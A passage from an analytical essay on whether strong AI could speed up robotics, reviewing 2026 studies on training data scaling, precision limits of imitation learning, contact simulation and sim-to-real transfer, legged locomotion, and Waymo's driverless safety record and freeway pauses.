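As training data grows, prediction error can fall smoothly well before a robot becomes useful. *IronMind* (2026), from the Chinese company XPENG, trained a humanoid's policy on between 250 and 10,000 hours of data, mostly human video. The error fell steadily throughout, but on six tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions, the robot's success rate never exceeded 11.7% with up to 5,000 hours of data, then jumped to 55% with 10,000. Dyna saw an even sharper jump on a task that involved turning a key in a lockbox, where the robot scored zero with up to 100,000 hours and 90% with a million.

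One likely reason is that every step of a job has to go right, as with the toys that Helix 2.5 put away. In a ten-step job, raising the success rate for each step from 70% to 95% raises the rate for the whole job from about 3% to 60%. A robot that always fails at the whole job may therefore be quite close to succeeding, which makes it hard to forecast progress from success rates.

The IronMind jump was measured over only 60 attempts per model, so its exact size is uncertain. The robot still needed about 40,000 teleoperated episodes of its own. Training the model to also predict depth and future images made its predicted reaches more accurate in offline tests but lowered the success rate on the real robot from 55% to 32%.

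Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, looked more closely at what the extra video improves. They trained models on 100 to 50,000 hours of human video, gave each one the same 50 robot demonstrations per task, and tested them on 50 simulated two-armed tasks. These are the success rates for their stronger design:

| Test conditions | No human video | 100 hours | 50,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
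| Same scene as the robot demonstrations | 87.9% | 87–89% | 87–89% |
| New backgrounds and table surfaces | 29.2% | 49.1% | 73.2% |
| New backgrounds, lighting, clutter and table height | 7.7% | 21.5% | 42.9% |

More human video helped almost entirely with changed surroundings. It made almost no difference in the familiar scene, where the robot demonstrations were already enough, although a weaker design did improve there, from 71% to 80%, as the video increased from 100 to 10,000 hours. Physical robots showed the same pattern. When the researchers changed the tablecloth or the lighting, a robot trained without human video succeeded in 2.5% of attempts (1 of 40), while one trained on 50,000 hours of it succeeded in 67.5%. This is a big step towards the "varied, unfamiliar" part of dexterity, but it is weaker evidence about fine control, because the robots had simple grippers and the training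 reduced each human hand to a wrist position and how far the hand was open.

*EgoStudy* (2026) found that additional first-person video improved predictions of finger movement less than predictions of wrist movement. This is a problem for dexterity, because Zheng and colleagues found that a model trained only on people's wrist movements did poorly on all five of their tasks, often holding tools too weakly or closing the hand too early.

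Human video can replace much of the robot data. Ma and colleagues compared equal hours of each and found that human video gave better results from 500 hours upwards. At 5,000 hours, the success rate with new backgrounds was 52% after training on human video and 46% after training on robot recordings. *HumanScale* (2026) had already found that human video led to lower prediction error. In another test with new backgrounds, Ma and colleagues found that a model trained on 5,000 hours of human video and five robot demonstrations per task beat one trained on 50 demonstrations per task and no human video.

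Performance rose faster when Ma and colleagues added hours of recordings of new tasks and scenes than when they added more recordings of those already in the dataset.

Choosing relevant human recordings can also improve a robot's performance. In *SiMDex*, Lin, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026) searched 32 million short samples of human movement for ones with a similar instruction, hand position and motion to each robot demonstration, and kept less than 5% of the collection. A robot trained with these samples scored 61.7% on three industrial tasks, compared with 47.7% for one trained with the same amount of randomly chosen human data.

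The selection didn't help with a task that used a drill, and the original collection contained no drilling. The software also matched movements without information about force, so it sometimes paired the robot's nearly motionless drilling with people moving a tool back and forth. Better selection can make a collection more useful, but it can't add missing recordings.

### The cost of tighter tolerances

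All these experiments ask how well a robot copes with variety. Factories often need the opposite, the same job done very precisely. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured how many demonstrations a policy needs as the tolerance shrinks. They used three simulated tasks, one of which was pushing a square peg into a square hole, and varied the gap between peg and hole from 10 mm down to 4 mm. Their results fit this law:

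log(N) = m / (P − c) + n

*N* is the number of demonstrations needed for a chosen success rate, and *P* is the tolerance in millimetres. The constants *m* and *n* depend on the task and the success rate. The constant *c* is the tightest tolerance the whole system can reach, no matter how much data is collected. As *P* approaches *c*, the fraction grows without limit, and *N* grows even faster because the law gives the logarithm of *N*.

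For the peg, *c* was 2.35 mm. With the fitted value of *m* for a 50% success rate, 8.59, halving the gap from 10 mm to 5 mm takes about 8 times as many demonstrations. Going from 5 mm to 4 mm takes another 7 times as many. The next millimetre would take about 3,000 times as many, though that is outside the range the researchers tested. A 90% success rate is much more expensive, and halving the gap from 10 mm to 5 mm then takes over 1,000 times as many demonstrations. (Part of that figure is also extrapolation.)

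Taken literally, the law would make imitation learning hopeless for a lot of assembly work, where parts often fit together to within a fraction of a millimetre. But *c* belongs to the system and can change:

| Set-up | Tightest reachable gap (*c*) |
|---|---|
| Without the wrist camera | 3.85 mm |
| Standard | 2.35 mm |
| Clearer demonstrations | 1.27 mm |
| Less variation in objects and positions | 1.00 mm |

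Clearer demonstrations improved the policy in a way that no number of the original ones could have. The originals came from a cautious program that made small corrections at the edge of the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time with a 5 mm gap. The researchers replaced it with a program that pushed the peg straight in. The new program failed about half the time, but they kept only its successes, and the policy learned better from those because it was easier to tell from the image what to do next.

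The experiments covered only imitation learning in simulation. Conventional control programs have long done precise assembly without training data, and reinforcement learning might follow a different law, so 2.35 mm is not a limit on robots in general. The result is still a strong objection to the idea that companies can get from folding towels to assembling gearboxes just by recording more data of every kind.

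### What strong AI would change

Strong AI could make much better use of existing recordings. The IronMind team already uses a vision-language model to cut long videos into short clips and describe the action in each one. Ma and colleagues discarded more than half of their 104,289 hours of raw video, partly because the hands were out of view or the estimated movements jumped about. A better AI could recover some of that video by tracking hands more accurately. It could also select data the way SiMDex does, but with a much better understanding of what each clip shows.

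Once AI cognition is solved, a robot might need far fewer examples, and current models are already moving in that direction. The model in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) adapted to a new robot after 30 minutes of recordings of that robot. Zheng and colleagues added a short training stage in which people and robots did similar tasks, using 50 hours of human recordings and only 4 hours of robot recordings. Their robot then learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, and scored 0.88 out of 1. It had already practised other kinds of folding during the added stage, so the task was not entirely new to it.

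A more intelligent AI would not shorten the time it takes to record physical contact, because the recording happens in real time. The AI could notice within minutes that a dataset contains no drilling, but a person or a robot would still have to use a drill to record the missing data.

Many robots can record those hours in parallel, however. At 20 hours a day, 100 robots would need 500 days to record a million hours of contact, while 10,000 robots would need five. At Binder's estimate of $30,000 per robot, the larger fleet would cost $300 million, which is affordable for a big AI company. The supply of video could grow even faster if AI were already directing human workers through cameras, as Davidson and Hadshar expect. Ten million people each working 2,000 hours a year would record 20 billion hours annually, slightly more than the absurd-looking total from Dyna's straight line.

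So the number of hours probably wouldn't hold premise 3 back for decades, provided that companies have thousands of robots that can survive the work. The precision results point to a more stubborn problem, because a larger fleet would only record more failures if the robots' cameras or demonstrations weren't good enough for a tight fit. Engineers would have to improve the robots or the teaching before the extra data became useful.

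## Training in simulation for tasks that depend on contact

A simulator is a program that calculates how a robot and the objects around it would move. Physical contact can only be recorded in real time, but a computer can run thousands of simulated robots at once, so simulation could remove that limit. When OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a cube, its computers produced about two years of simulated practice per hour (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018, *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*).

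If simulated practice were as good as real practice, premise 3 would be mostly true for data, because companies could get more experience by buying chips. But while a simulator can predict quite well how an arm will swing through empty air, it is much less reliable once the arm touches something.

### How a simulator calculates contact

Contact forces come from atoms repelling each other and from microscopic bumps that stick and interlock. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) explains that nobody can simulate those processes directly at the scale of a robot. Simulators instead use rules for the overall effects of contact, such as that objects don't pass through each other and that friction takes energy away when surfaces slide.

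Suppose a fingertip is near a screw. Call the gap between them *d* and the force pushing them apart *f*. The basic rule is:

d ≥ 0, f ≥ 0, d × f = 0

The gap can't be negative because solid objects don't overlap. The force can't be negative because an ordinary surface can push but not pull. Their product is zero, so at least one of them is always zero. For example, a fingertip exerts no force on the screw until the gap between them closes.

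Friction has a limit that depends on the same force:

friction ≤ μ × f

The number *μ* describes how well the two surfaces grip each other. If *μ* is 0.5 and the fingertip presses with 10 newtons, friction can resist a sideways pull of up to 5 newtons. The screw stays put below that limit. At the limit it can slide, and friction then opposes the motion.

These rules are short but hard to solve. Each point of contact may be open, sticking or sliding, so ten points allow 3¹⁰ (about 59,000) combinations. The force at one point also affects the others. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 learning methods for robot hands, reports that some situations have several solutions or none.

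Most simulators therefore approximate the rules to get an answer quickly. One common method applies a contact force to a sliding object before it touches the surface, at a distance of roughly the time step multiplied by *μ* and the sliding speed. With a step of 1/120 of a second, a *μ* of 0.5 and a speed of 10 cm per second, that distance is about 0.4 mm. A gap of that size is harmless when a robot is picking up a mug, but it is 20 times the clearance in the tightest insertion tests. *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) found that some common approximations severely widen the "reality gap", the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and on a real robot.

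Many simulators also treat contact as a stiff spring, so that objects overlap a little and the force grows with the overlap. At a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, an error of 0.1 mm in an object's position changes the force by:

100,000 N/m × 0.0001 m = 10 N

In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured average peak forces of only about 3 newtons when a robot fitted pegs into tight holes. An error too small to see could turn a gentle touch into a hard shove, or into no touch at all.

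A softer simulated spring would reduce this sensitivity, but objects would then sink into each other. At 1,000 newtons per metre, a 10-newton grip would push a fingertip a centimetre into the screw. Making the arm springy works better. If the arm yields at 1,000 newtons per metre while the contact stays stiff, the same 0.1 mm error changes the force by only about 0.1 newtons. This is one reason insertion policies trained in simulation can work on real robots.

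Hands are harder to simulate than arms. A grasp involves many lasting contacts, often close to slipping, on an object much lighter than the hand. The choice of contact model matters less for walking, and hardly affects a four-legged robot's speed on flat ground. Abuelsamen describes a test in which researchers closed a simulated hand around a capsule and looked for the longest time step at which each simulator kept the capsule in the hand. That time step varied by a factor of 500 across four simulators. In another comparison, 54% of a set of two-handed grasps succeeded in one simulator and about half as many succeeded in a second, which had lower friction.

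Training can also make these errors worse, because reinforcement learning exploits whatever raises the score, including mistakes in the physics. For example, an object that gets tangled inside the simulated hand can't fall out, so the grasp counts as a success. Abuelsamen found no paper that measured how deeply the hand sank into the object in the same simulated physics used to train the policy.

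### What simulators get wrong

Friction is one of the weakest parts of contact simulation. A simulator usually represents it with a single number for each pair of surfaces, while real friction changes with dust, oil and wear. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) notes that MuJoCo, a simulator popular with robotics researchers, can produce unphysical behaviour when objects slip. Rolling is also sensitive to small details. OpenAI's robot hand could turn a block many times but managed only a few rotations of a sphere, possibly because the simulator left out screw holes in the hand.

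Deformation is another problem. The fastest simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid, but a real rubber fingertip flattens against a screw and grips it over an area. Cloth and cables are even harder to simulate. Six numbers describe the position and angle of a rigid block, but describing a crumpled shirt takes thousands, and any of its folds can touch another. Only one of the methods in Abuelsamen's survey specialises in deformable objects.

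Many robot hands also contain cables. OpenAI's real hand pulled its joints with cables called tendons, which can stretch and rub, while the simulated version turned each joint directly.

Touch signals are difficult to simulate because the simulator has to model the sensor as well as the contact. Andrychowicz and colleagues ignored the touch sensors in their robot hand's fingertips, which also responded to air pressure and temperature. One of the main simulators for camera-based touch sensors leaves out slip, which a hand needs to detect.

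Training in simulation can still work for soft robots. *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?* (2026) approximated flexible, tendon-driven robots in a rigid-body simulator. Policies trained there succeeded in 73% of simulated attempts at two tasks, grasping and pressing a switch, and in 76% and 78% of real attempts. With just over 20 real attempts at each task, the small improvement could easily be chance, but success rates clearly did not collapse on the real robots.

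### Five ways to close the gap

The most direct remedy is to measure the real robot. Engineers send the same commands to the real hand and the simulated one, record how the joints move, and adjust the simulated masses, friction and motors until the recordings match. *Tactile In-Hand Object Rotation* (2026) recorded one hand with each of its four fingers pointing downwards in turn, because gravity loads the joints differently in each position.

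Sometimes the structure of the simulation has to change as well. *Aero Hand Open* (2026) models the actual route of every cable in a robot hand. It also replays a fixed series of commands on the real and simulated hands, with the policy switched off. If the two hands move alike, the remaining error must come from the policy's reactions, not the model of the cables.

Measuring how closely a simulator matches the real robot can make a large difference to how well a policy works outside simulation. In one experiment that Abuelsamen reviews, researchers tuned several versions of a simulator and ranked them by how well they matched the robot. The policy trained in the closest match grasped an object in 8 of 10 real attempts, while the policy trained in the worst match never did.

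Domain randomisation accepts that the measurements will never be perfect. Instead of training a policy in one simulation, developers train it in a great many, each with slightly different physics. OpenAI chose new values within these ranges, among others, at the start of each attempt:

| Property | Range, relative to the measured or standard value |
|---|---|
| Size of the object | 95% to 105% |
| Masses of the object and parts of the hand | 50% to 150% |
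| Surface friction | 70% to 130% |
| Damping in the joints | 30% to 300% |
| Strength of the motors' response | 75% to 150% |

It also added delays, small random pushes and moments when the tracking system failed to detect a marker. A policy that works under all these conditions has a good chance of working on the real hand, whose properties hopefully fall within the simulated ranges.

Such a policy works best with a memory, which lets it work out which version of the physics it is dealing with. After OpenAI's policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, whether the block was larger or smaller than average could be predicted correctly from the policy's internal state in 80% of cases. On the real hand, the policy with a memory turned the block a median of 13 times in a row, compared with 3.5 for one without.

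Randomising the simulation slows learning. OpenAI's policy needed about 3 years of simulated practice without randomisation and about 100 years with it. The 100 years still took only 50 hours of computing, compared with an hour and a half for the 3 years.

A third remedy, teacher-student training, uses information that is available in a simulator but that no robot could obtain. Developers first train a "teacher" policy that receives the object's exact position, speed, weight and friction. They then train a "student" policy to reproduce the teacher's movements using only what the real robot will have, such as camera images and joint angles. The task is easier for the teacher to learn because it receives exact data even about what the fingers hide. The student has to estimate what is hidden, but it has good movements to copy. Abuelsamen counts 23 methods that work this way.

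Learned corrections come from a small extra network trained on real measurements. The network can correct the simulator, for example by predicting how a real motor's response will differ from the simulated one, or it can correct the policy. *DexFormer* (2026) describes a system called DexNDM, which collects data from a real hand without human help and learns how each joint responds. DexNDM then trains a second controller that adjusts the movements of the simulation-trained policy. *SPARR* (2026) takes a similar approach to assembly, with the correction learned on the real robot.

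Finally, developers can mix in some real data, either by continuing to train a policy on the robot after training it in simulation or by using simulation to multiply human demonstrations. A system called DexMimicGen turned 60 human demonstrations into 21,000 simulated ones. According to Abuelsamen, a real two-handed humanoid then succeeded at a task it never managed when trained on the original 60 alone.

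Strong AI could do much of the work in these remedies, because writing simulation code, choosing ranges and designing scores can all be done on a computer. The choice of score can determine whether training works. When Ma and colleagues rewarded a simulated robot for bringing a hexagonal peg closer to its final position, it almost never learned to insert it. When they gave it more credit for moving down only once the peg was lined up, its success rate reached 98.2%.

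Language models can already write such scores. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that scores written by Eureka, a system that used GPT-4, beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. GPT-4 is very old by current standards. Eureka's successor, DrEureka, also chose randomisation ranges for a robot hand about as well as people did. This is good evidence for premise 3, although it concerns only the work done inside a computer.

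### OpenAI's cube and its successors

OpenAI's 2018 hand had five fingers and 24 degrees of freedom. The task was to turn a block to a random target angle, then to another, until the hand dropped it, ran out of time or reached 50 successes. These are the median scores from ten attempts on the real hand with each version of the policy:

| Training simulation | Median successes in a row |
|---|---|
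| All randomisations | 13 |
| No noise in the observations | 8.5 |
| No variation in physical properties | 2 |
| No added delays, pushes or similar effects | 2 |
| No randomisation | 0 |

The fully randomised policy had a median score of 50 in simulation, the highest possible. So randomisation turned a useless policy into an impressive one, but left a large gap between performance in simulation and on the physical robot.

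A year later, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI trained the hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube and automated the randomisation (*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, 2019). Training began with a single simulation, and the program widened the range of each property whenever the policy did well enough at the edge of that range. The researchers didn't try to match the simulated cube's dynamics to the real cube's.

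The best policy, trained for months, completed half of a thorough scramble in 60% of attempts and the whole scramble in 20%. Scrambling the cube this way is as hard as solving it from the scrambled position. The whole sequence takes 43 successful turns and flips, so a 20% success rate implies about 96% reliability per step if the steps are independent. Sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. When the policy relied on cameras for those angles instead, it never completed the full sequence.

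The experiment is a small, clear case of solved cognition without reliable dexterity. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn almost instantly, but the hand still failed four times out of five. This shows that making a perfect plan may be easier than carrying it out, but it doesn't refute premise 1, because the software can only solve cubes.

Akkaya and colleagues retested the 2018 policy on their updated equipment. Its median fell from 13 to 2, presumably because the hand and the simulation had both changed. A factory that replaced worn parts every few weeks would need a policy much less sensitive to changes in hardware.

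Computing power soon became a smaller obstacle. OpenAI's original training took 30 hours on 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics chips. Abuelsamen reports that NVIDIA's Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs entirely on graphics chips, later reproduced the task in under an hour on one chip. *DeXtreme* (2022) used a similar method to give a different hand about 42 years of simulated practice in two and a half days on eight chips.

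Better contact information has since helped. In *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a hand trained only in simulation averaged 25.1 successful rotations in a row on real hardware. Without readings of contact force, the average fell to 13.2. (OpenAI's average in 2018 was 18.8, but the hands and tasks differ too much for a fair comparison.)

Finger shape also matters. *Robust In-Hand Manipulation via Priors in Reinforcement Learning and Mechanical Design* (2026) reports that combining a better score with redesigned fingertips raised the rate of completing a full turn in simulation from 18.2% to 71.0%. Either change alone raised it to only about 40%. The real hand showed the same pattern.

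### Fitting parts together

Assembly is closer than cube turning to what the industrial explosion needs, and NVIDIA has laid much of the groundwork for training robots to do it in simulation. Its Factory software made simulating contact between closely fitting parts fast enough to do in bulk. Later systems trained in simulation and then assembled real parts. AutoMate trained one policy to assemble 20 different sets of parts, and FORGE added force readings and learned to insert pegs, mesh gears and thread nuts. NVIDIA's assembly code also discourages policies from pushing simulated parts through each other, by measuring how far the parts overlap and lowering the score as the overlap approaches 1 mm.

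Ma and colleagues built on Factory and have the most impressive insertion results so far. Their robot fitted real pegs into holes with a clearance of 0.02 mm, less than the width of a human hair, without any real-world training. They compared policies with and without readings from force sensors in the fingertips:

| Shape of peg | Without force readings | With force readings |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
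| Hexagon | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Triangle | 14 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| L-shape | 6 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

Force readings helped because they showed which way the peg was catching. They also made the skill more general. In simulation, a policy trained with force readings on only round pegs fitted L-shaped ones 75.3% of the time, compared with 3.6% for a policy trained without them.

The system then became the first to complete all 20 insertions on a standard test board. In a final test, a policy that had trained only on a simulated hexagonal peg tried eight unfamiliar tasks, including plugging in a USB connector, meshing gears and joining connectors from electric car batteries. It succeeded in 152 of 160 attempts, or 95%.

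Xu and colleagues had found that policies imitating demonstrations in simulation couldn't handle gaps smaller than 1 to 4 mm, however many demonstrations they had. Ma and colleagues' robot worked at a clearance at least 50 times smaller. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Xu's policies relied on camera images while Ma's robot had force readings and a known hole position. Ma's result does show that some learned policies can handle precise contact.

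The robot's job was also narrower than an assembly worker's. Each test began with the part already in the gripper, or with separate software putting it there. Someone had already guided the arm by hand to record where the hole was. When the researchers shifted the recorded position of a hexagonal hole by 2 to 3 mm, success fell to 11 of 15 tries, even with force readings. The gripper always pointed straight down, so the policy only had to control position and one angle of rotation. Picking a connector out of a tray, turning it the right way up and finding the socket behind a dashboard would be a much harder test of dexterity.

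Robots can do some contact tasks with very little sensing. The policy in *Blind Precise Assembly* (2026) inserted a peg into a hole using only readings from the joints, with no camera, force sensor or record of where the hole was. It started near the hole, pressed the peg against the surface and swept it around until it dropped in. It succeeded in 173 of 237 attempts on a real robot, or 73%, and in 66% with a clearance of 0.5 mm on each side.

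Performance is worse when a multi-fingered hand has to pick up, turn and insert a part itself. In *Play2Perfect* (2026), a hand trained in simulation did all three steps and succeeded in 10 of 10 attempts with a clearance of 10 mm, 9 of 10 with 2 mm and 6 of 10 with 0.5 mm. Across three assembly tasks, it failed in 18 of 60 real attempts. It dropped the object in eight of these, ran out of time in six and lost track of the object's position in four.

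Small samples make reported success rates hard to compare. Abuelsamen finds that these rates are most often based on ten real-world attempts. Even with 20 attempts per policy, a gap of 20 percentage points between two policies could be due to chance.

Two hands are harder again, because each hand moves the object the other one is holding. Simulation-trained pairs of hands can twist the lids off unfamiliar bottles. Passing an object from one hand to the other is more difficult, and one of the leading simulation-trained systems managed it in 52.5% of real attempts. A system called HATO passed a slippery object in all ten of its attempts after imitating human operators, with touch sensors and no simulation at all. (The robots and objects were different, so this doesn't prove that imitation is better.)

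Researchers seem unwilling to rely on simulation alone. In Abuelsamen's survey, 13 methods from 2023 were trained in simulation and 4 on demonstrations. By 2025, 22 of the year's 34 papers used methods trained on demonstrations. Fashion probably explains some of this shift, but the shift would be odd if simulation had already solved the data problem for robot hands.

### Learned simulators

A developer can also train a network to predict what will happen and use it as the simulator. The network learns how cloth or sticky tape behaves from recordings, so nobody has to write equations for them.

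*World-Gymnast* (2026) trains a robot's control policy, a vision-language-action model, inside predicted video. A video model trained on real recordings predicts how the camera's view will change after each robot movement, and reinforcement learning strengthens the movements that lead to success. This training improved the policy's performance on real robots. Practice can start from a single photograph, so a robot could in principle photograph an unfamiliar kitchen and rehearse in predicted video before touching anything. *WoVR+* (2026) applies the method to longer jobs made up of several skills, and its video model has to keep the views from different cameras consistent.

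Video models can generate convincing video with the wrong physics, especially since video doesn't record force directly. If most of the training recordings show successes, a model may also predict success when a real attempt would fail. Reinforcement learning would then exploit this error, as it does errors in hand-written physics. Video models therefore look most promising for tasks in which the robot can see what matters, such as folding towels, and least promising for inserting parts that fit tightly.

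Learned simulators can predict how a hand and objects move, rather than predicting video. In *Deep Dynamics Models for Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2019), a network learned how a real hand and two loose balls moved together. The hand could rotate the balls in its palm after less than four hours of real practice, with no hand-written physics. *DexMimicAnything* (2026) trains a single model of a hand and many objects that also predicts which fingers will make contact. It mentions earlier work in which a model trained on nine objects was useful for 49.

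*Generalizable Robotic Insertion with World Models* (2026) uses a learned model to help a robot insert unfamiliar parts, guided only by a camera on its wrist. That could remove the need for someone to record the position of every hole. For tasks that depend on contact, these smaller models may be a better substitute than video, especially if they also learn from force sensors, but they still have to learn from real contact.

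### Is the remaining error a matter of computing, physics or measurement?

More computing power would help if simulators were inaccurate mainly because they simplify the physics to save computation. It clearly helps with soft objects, since a finer model of a shirt or a rubber fingertip takes far more calculation. For rigid parts, computing power is probably no longer the main limit. In one system Abuelsamen describes, which runs on graphics chips, physics takes only a few percent of the training time, and most of the rest is spent updating the policy. Its developers could use several times as much computation for the physics without slowing training much. AI could also write faster and more accurate software for simulating contact, which researchers can test almost entirely on a computer.

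Unknown physics would be harder to overcome. Scientists understand the forces between atoms very well, but they have no practical formula for calculating the exact friction between two worn, slightly oily surfaces from a description of them. A brilliant AI might find better approximations for friction, wear and soft skin, but it would still need experiments to check them, including slow wear tests.

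Even with a perfect formula, some movements would be unpredictable, like the path of Goldberg's pencil, so the robot has to react to what happens. Force readings let Ma and colleagues' robot do this, which suggests that many tasks don't require much better simulated physics.

Measurement looks like the largest remaining problem for rigid objects. A simulator may have adequate contact rules but the wrong values for friction, motor response or object position. Abuelsamen finds that where researchers have identified the cause of a failed transfer, it was usually the robot's perception or motors, not the contact rules. The evidence is thin, because in most papers the researchers guess at the cause without running an experiment to isolate it.

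If measurement is the main problem, AI could make progress fairly quickly. It could choose the most informative movements for a robot to try, update the simulator from the results and train a new policy overnight. Rodriguez, Rozen-Levy and Kamidi, of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, describe a version of this routine for the company's Atlas humanoid. They can train a policy one day, test it on the robot the next and use the results to improve the training. In simulation, Atlas practised lifting a small fridge for millions of hours with loads of 50 to 70 pounds (23 to 32 kg). The real robot then lifted more than 100 pounds (45 kg).

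That success came partly from the machine's design. Atlas has only two types of actuator in its body, both easy to simulate accurately, and the lift used sturdy grippers instead of delicate fingers. Rodriguez and colleagues still think the gap may never close completely. A hand with stretching tendons and soft skin is much harder to model, and it changes as it wears. Strong AI could remeasure such a hand every night, but only if the hand's sensors could detect the changes.

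## Mobility: what walking and driving machines show

An industrial explosion would need robots that can both move around and use their hands. Moravec treated perception and mobility as one problem, but progress on the two has been uneven. Legged robots have improved much faster than robot hands, even though developers train both in simulators with crude contact physics.

### Why simulation worked for walking

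In the landmark paper *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 44 kg. The controller used only readings from the joints and a motion sensor in the body, with no camera images. Training took place entirely in simulation, on rigid ground shaped into hills and steps. The real robot walked through mud, snow, undergrowth and running water, none of which the simulator included. In an underground robotics contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, the controller drove two robots through four 60-minute missions without a failure.

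Walking suits this kind of training partly because it involves few contacts. A trotting robot usually has two feet on the ground at a time, and the ground mostly stays still. A hand may touch a light object in ten places, and every touch can move it.

Walking is also simple to score. ANYmal's controller scored higher the faster it moved in the direction it was told to go, and the same score works on any ground. A program could therefore generate endless practice terrain and keep adjusting it so that the robot succeeded 50% to 90% of the time. Nobody has a single score that covers manipulation tasks as different as buttoning a shirt, starting a screw and routing a cable.

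Small mistakes in walking rarely matter, because another step soon follows. ANYmal put down a new pair of feet roughly every 0.4 seconds. When a front foot hit a 16.8 cm step, higher than the robot normally lifted its feet, the controller raised the foot further on the next swing, a reflex nobody had programmed. The robot could also climb steps of up to 13.4 cm with a 10 kg load that it had never carried in simulation. By contrast, a robot that cross-threads a screw may ruin the part before it can try again.

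Perhaps the biggest difference is that ANYmal only had to cross the mud, and what happened to the mud didn't matter. A hand has to leave an object in a particular state, so it needs much finer control over the effects of each contact.

Walking policies that do well in simulation can still fail on real robots. *LoComposition* (2026) compared two policies for a smaller four-legged robot, one trained with a penalty for wasting energy and one without. The policy without the penalty handled harder terrain in simulation, but it failed all five attempts at a real course with 10 cm and 20 cm platforms and a ramp. A simulated delay of 20 milliseconds nearly tripled its speed error, while the energy-saving policy's error grew by about a third.

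These results support premise 3, since cheap simulated practice replaced nearly all the real practice. They don't support premise 1. ANYmal's controller could only walk, and Lee and colleagues point out that it would have walked off a cliff if told to. GPT-6 Astra can explain what a cliff is, but it couldn't get Galbot's simulated humanoid to the end of an obstacle course.

### Running fast and stopping safely

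Two-legged robots have recently improved very quickly. In April 2026, a humanoid from the phone maker Honor won a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, compared with the human record of 57:20, according to the Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). Only six teams finished the previous year's race, all in more than two and a half hours and with operators guiding the robots throughout, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026).

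A robot that can run a race may still need a person to steer it. WYSU (2026) reports that about 40% of the robots in the 2026 race navigated by themselves, while people steered the rest. A remote-controlled robot crossed the line first, in 48:19, but the rules favoured autonomy, so another robot was the official winner. That robot hit a barricade and fell near the end, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

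At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August, a humanoid robot set a new 100-meter sprint record, but hit the padded barrier at the finish and fell with sparks flying from its waist (ABC News, *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record*, 2026). The roboticist Dennis Hong called the run a significant milestone, but said the more meaningful questions were whether robots could stop safely, notice unexpected obstacles, recover from mistakes and keep working.

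Endurance is also improving, at least for four-legged robots. Krywko (2026) reports in *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human* that a robot dog completed a marathon in 4:19:52 on one battery charge. This partly answers Timothy B. Lee's complaint that prototype robots operate for only an hour or two, although jogging along a road strains a machine much less than lifting castings all day.

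### Driving took much longer

Self-driving cars are a useful precedent because the car itself was never the main problem. Ordinary people could already drive cars well, so the equivalent of premise 2 was true from the start. The computer also has little to control, mainly steering, acceleration and braking.

Even so, driverless cars took a long time to develop. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as a Google project in 2009, started testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, as Narayanan notes in his newsletter AI as Normal Technology. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It now provides over half a million rides and drives more than 4 million miles a week, by its own count.

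The safety record is very good. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made a separate comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026):

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Type of crash | Reduction relative to human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, through June 2026 | 271.3 million | Any injury | 82% |
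| Waymo, through June 2026 | 271.3 million | Serious injury or death | 95% |
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | About 50 million | Any injury | 81% |
| IIHS, 2021 to 2024 | About 50 million | Serious enough to report to police | 68% |

Waymo's injury figure includes a correction for the 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without it, the reduction would still be about 74%. But the human figures exclude freeways, where Waymo had problems.

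On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the pause affected five of the company's 13 operating areas. City rides continued. Waymo says nobody was hurt and no car crashed.

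It was the second pause of the year. After similar incidents in May, Waymo had stopped freeway rides, made corrections and resumed in late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones.

### Would strong AI have removed the delay?

The freeway incidents look like failures of understanding. A learner driver who had never seen police hold back traffic would probably still know not to overtake the police. Someone who had driven into a construction closure once probably wouldn't need six months of corrections to avoid the next one. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person should therefore have much less trouble with rare events, because it wouldn't need examples of each one.

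An AI that could only do desk work might recognise the closure too late. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels 145 to 435 metres in the 5 to 15 seconds that Berman and colleagues' models usually needed to respond. A faster model would solve this, and a slow one might too if it looked far enough ahead.

Proving that a car is safe is a different problem. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes involving serious injury per million miles, or one every 4.8 million miles. A common statistical rule says that a fleet with no such crashes must drive about three times that distance to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no worse than people:

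3 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 14 million miles

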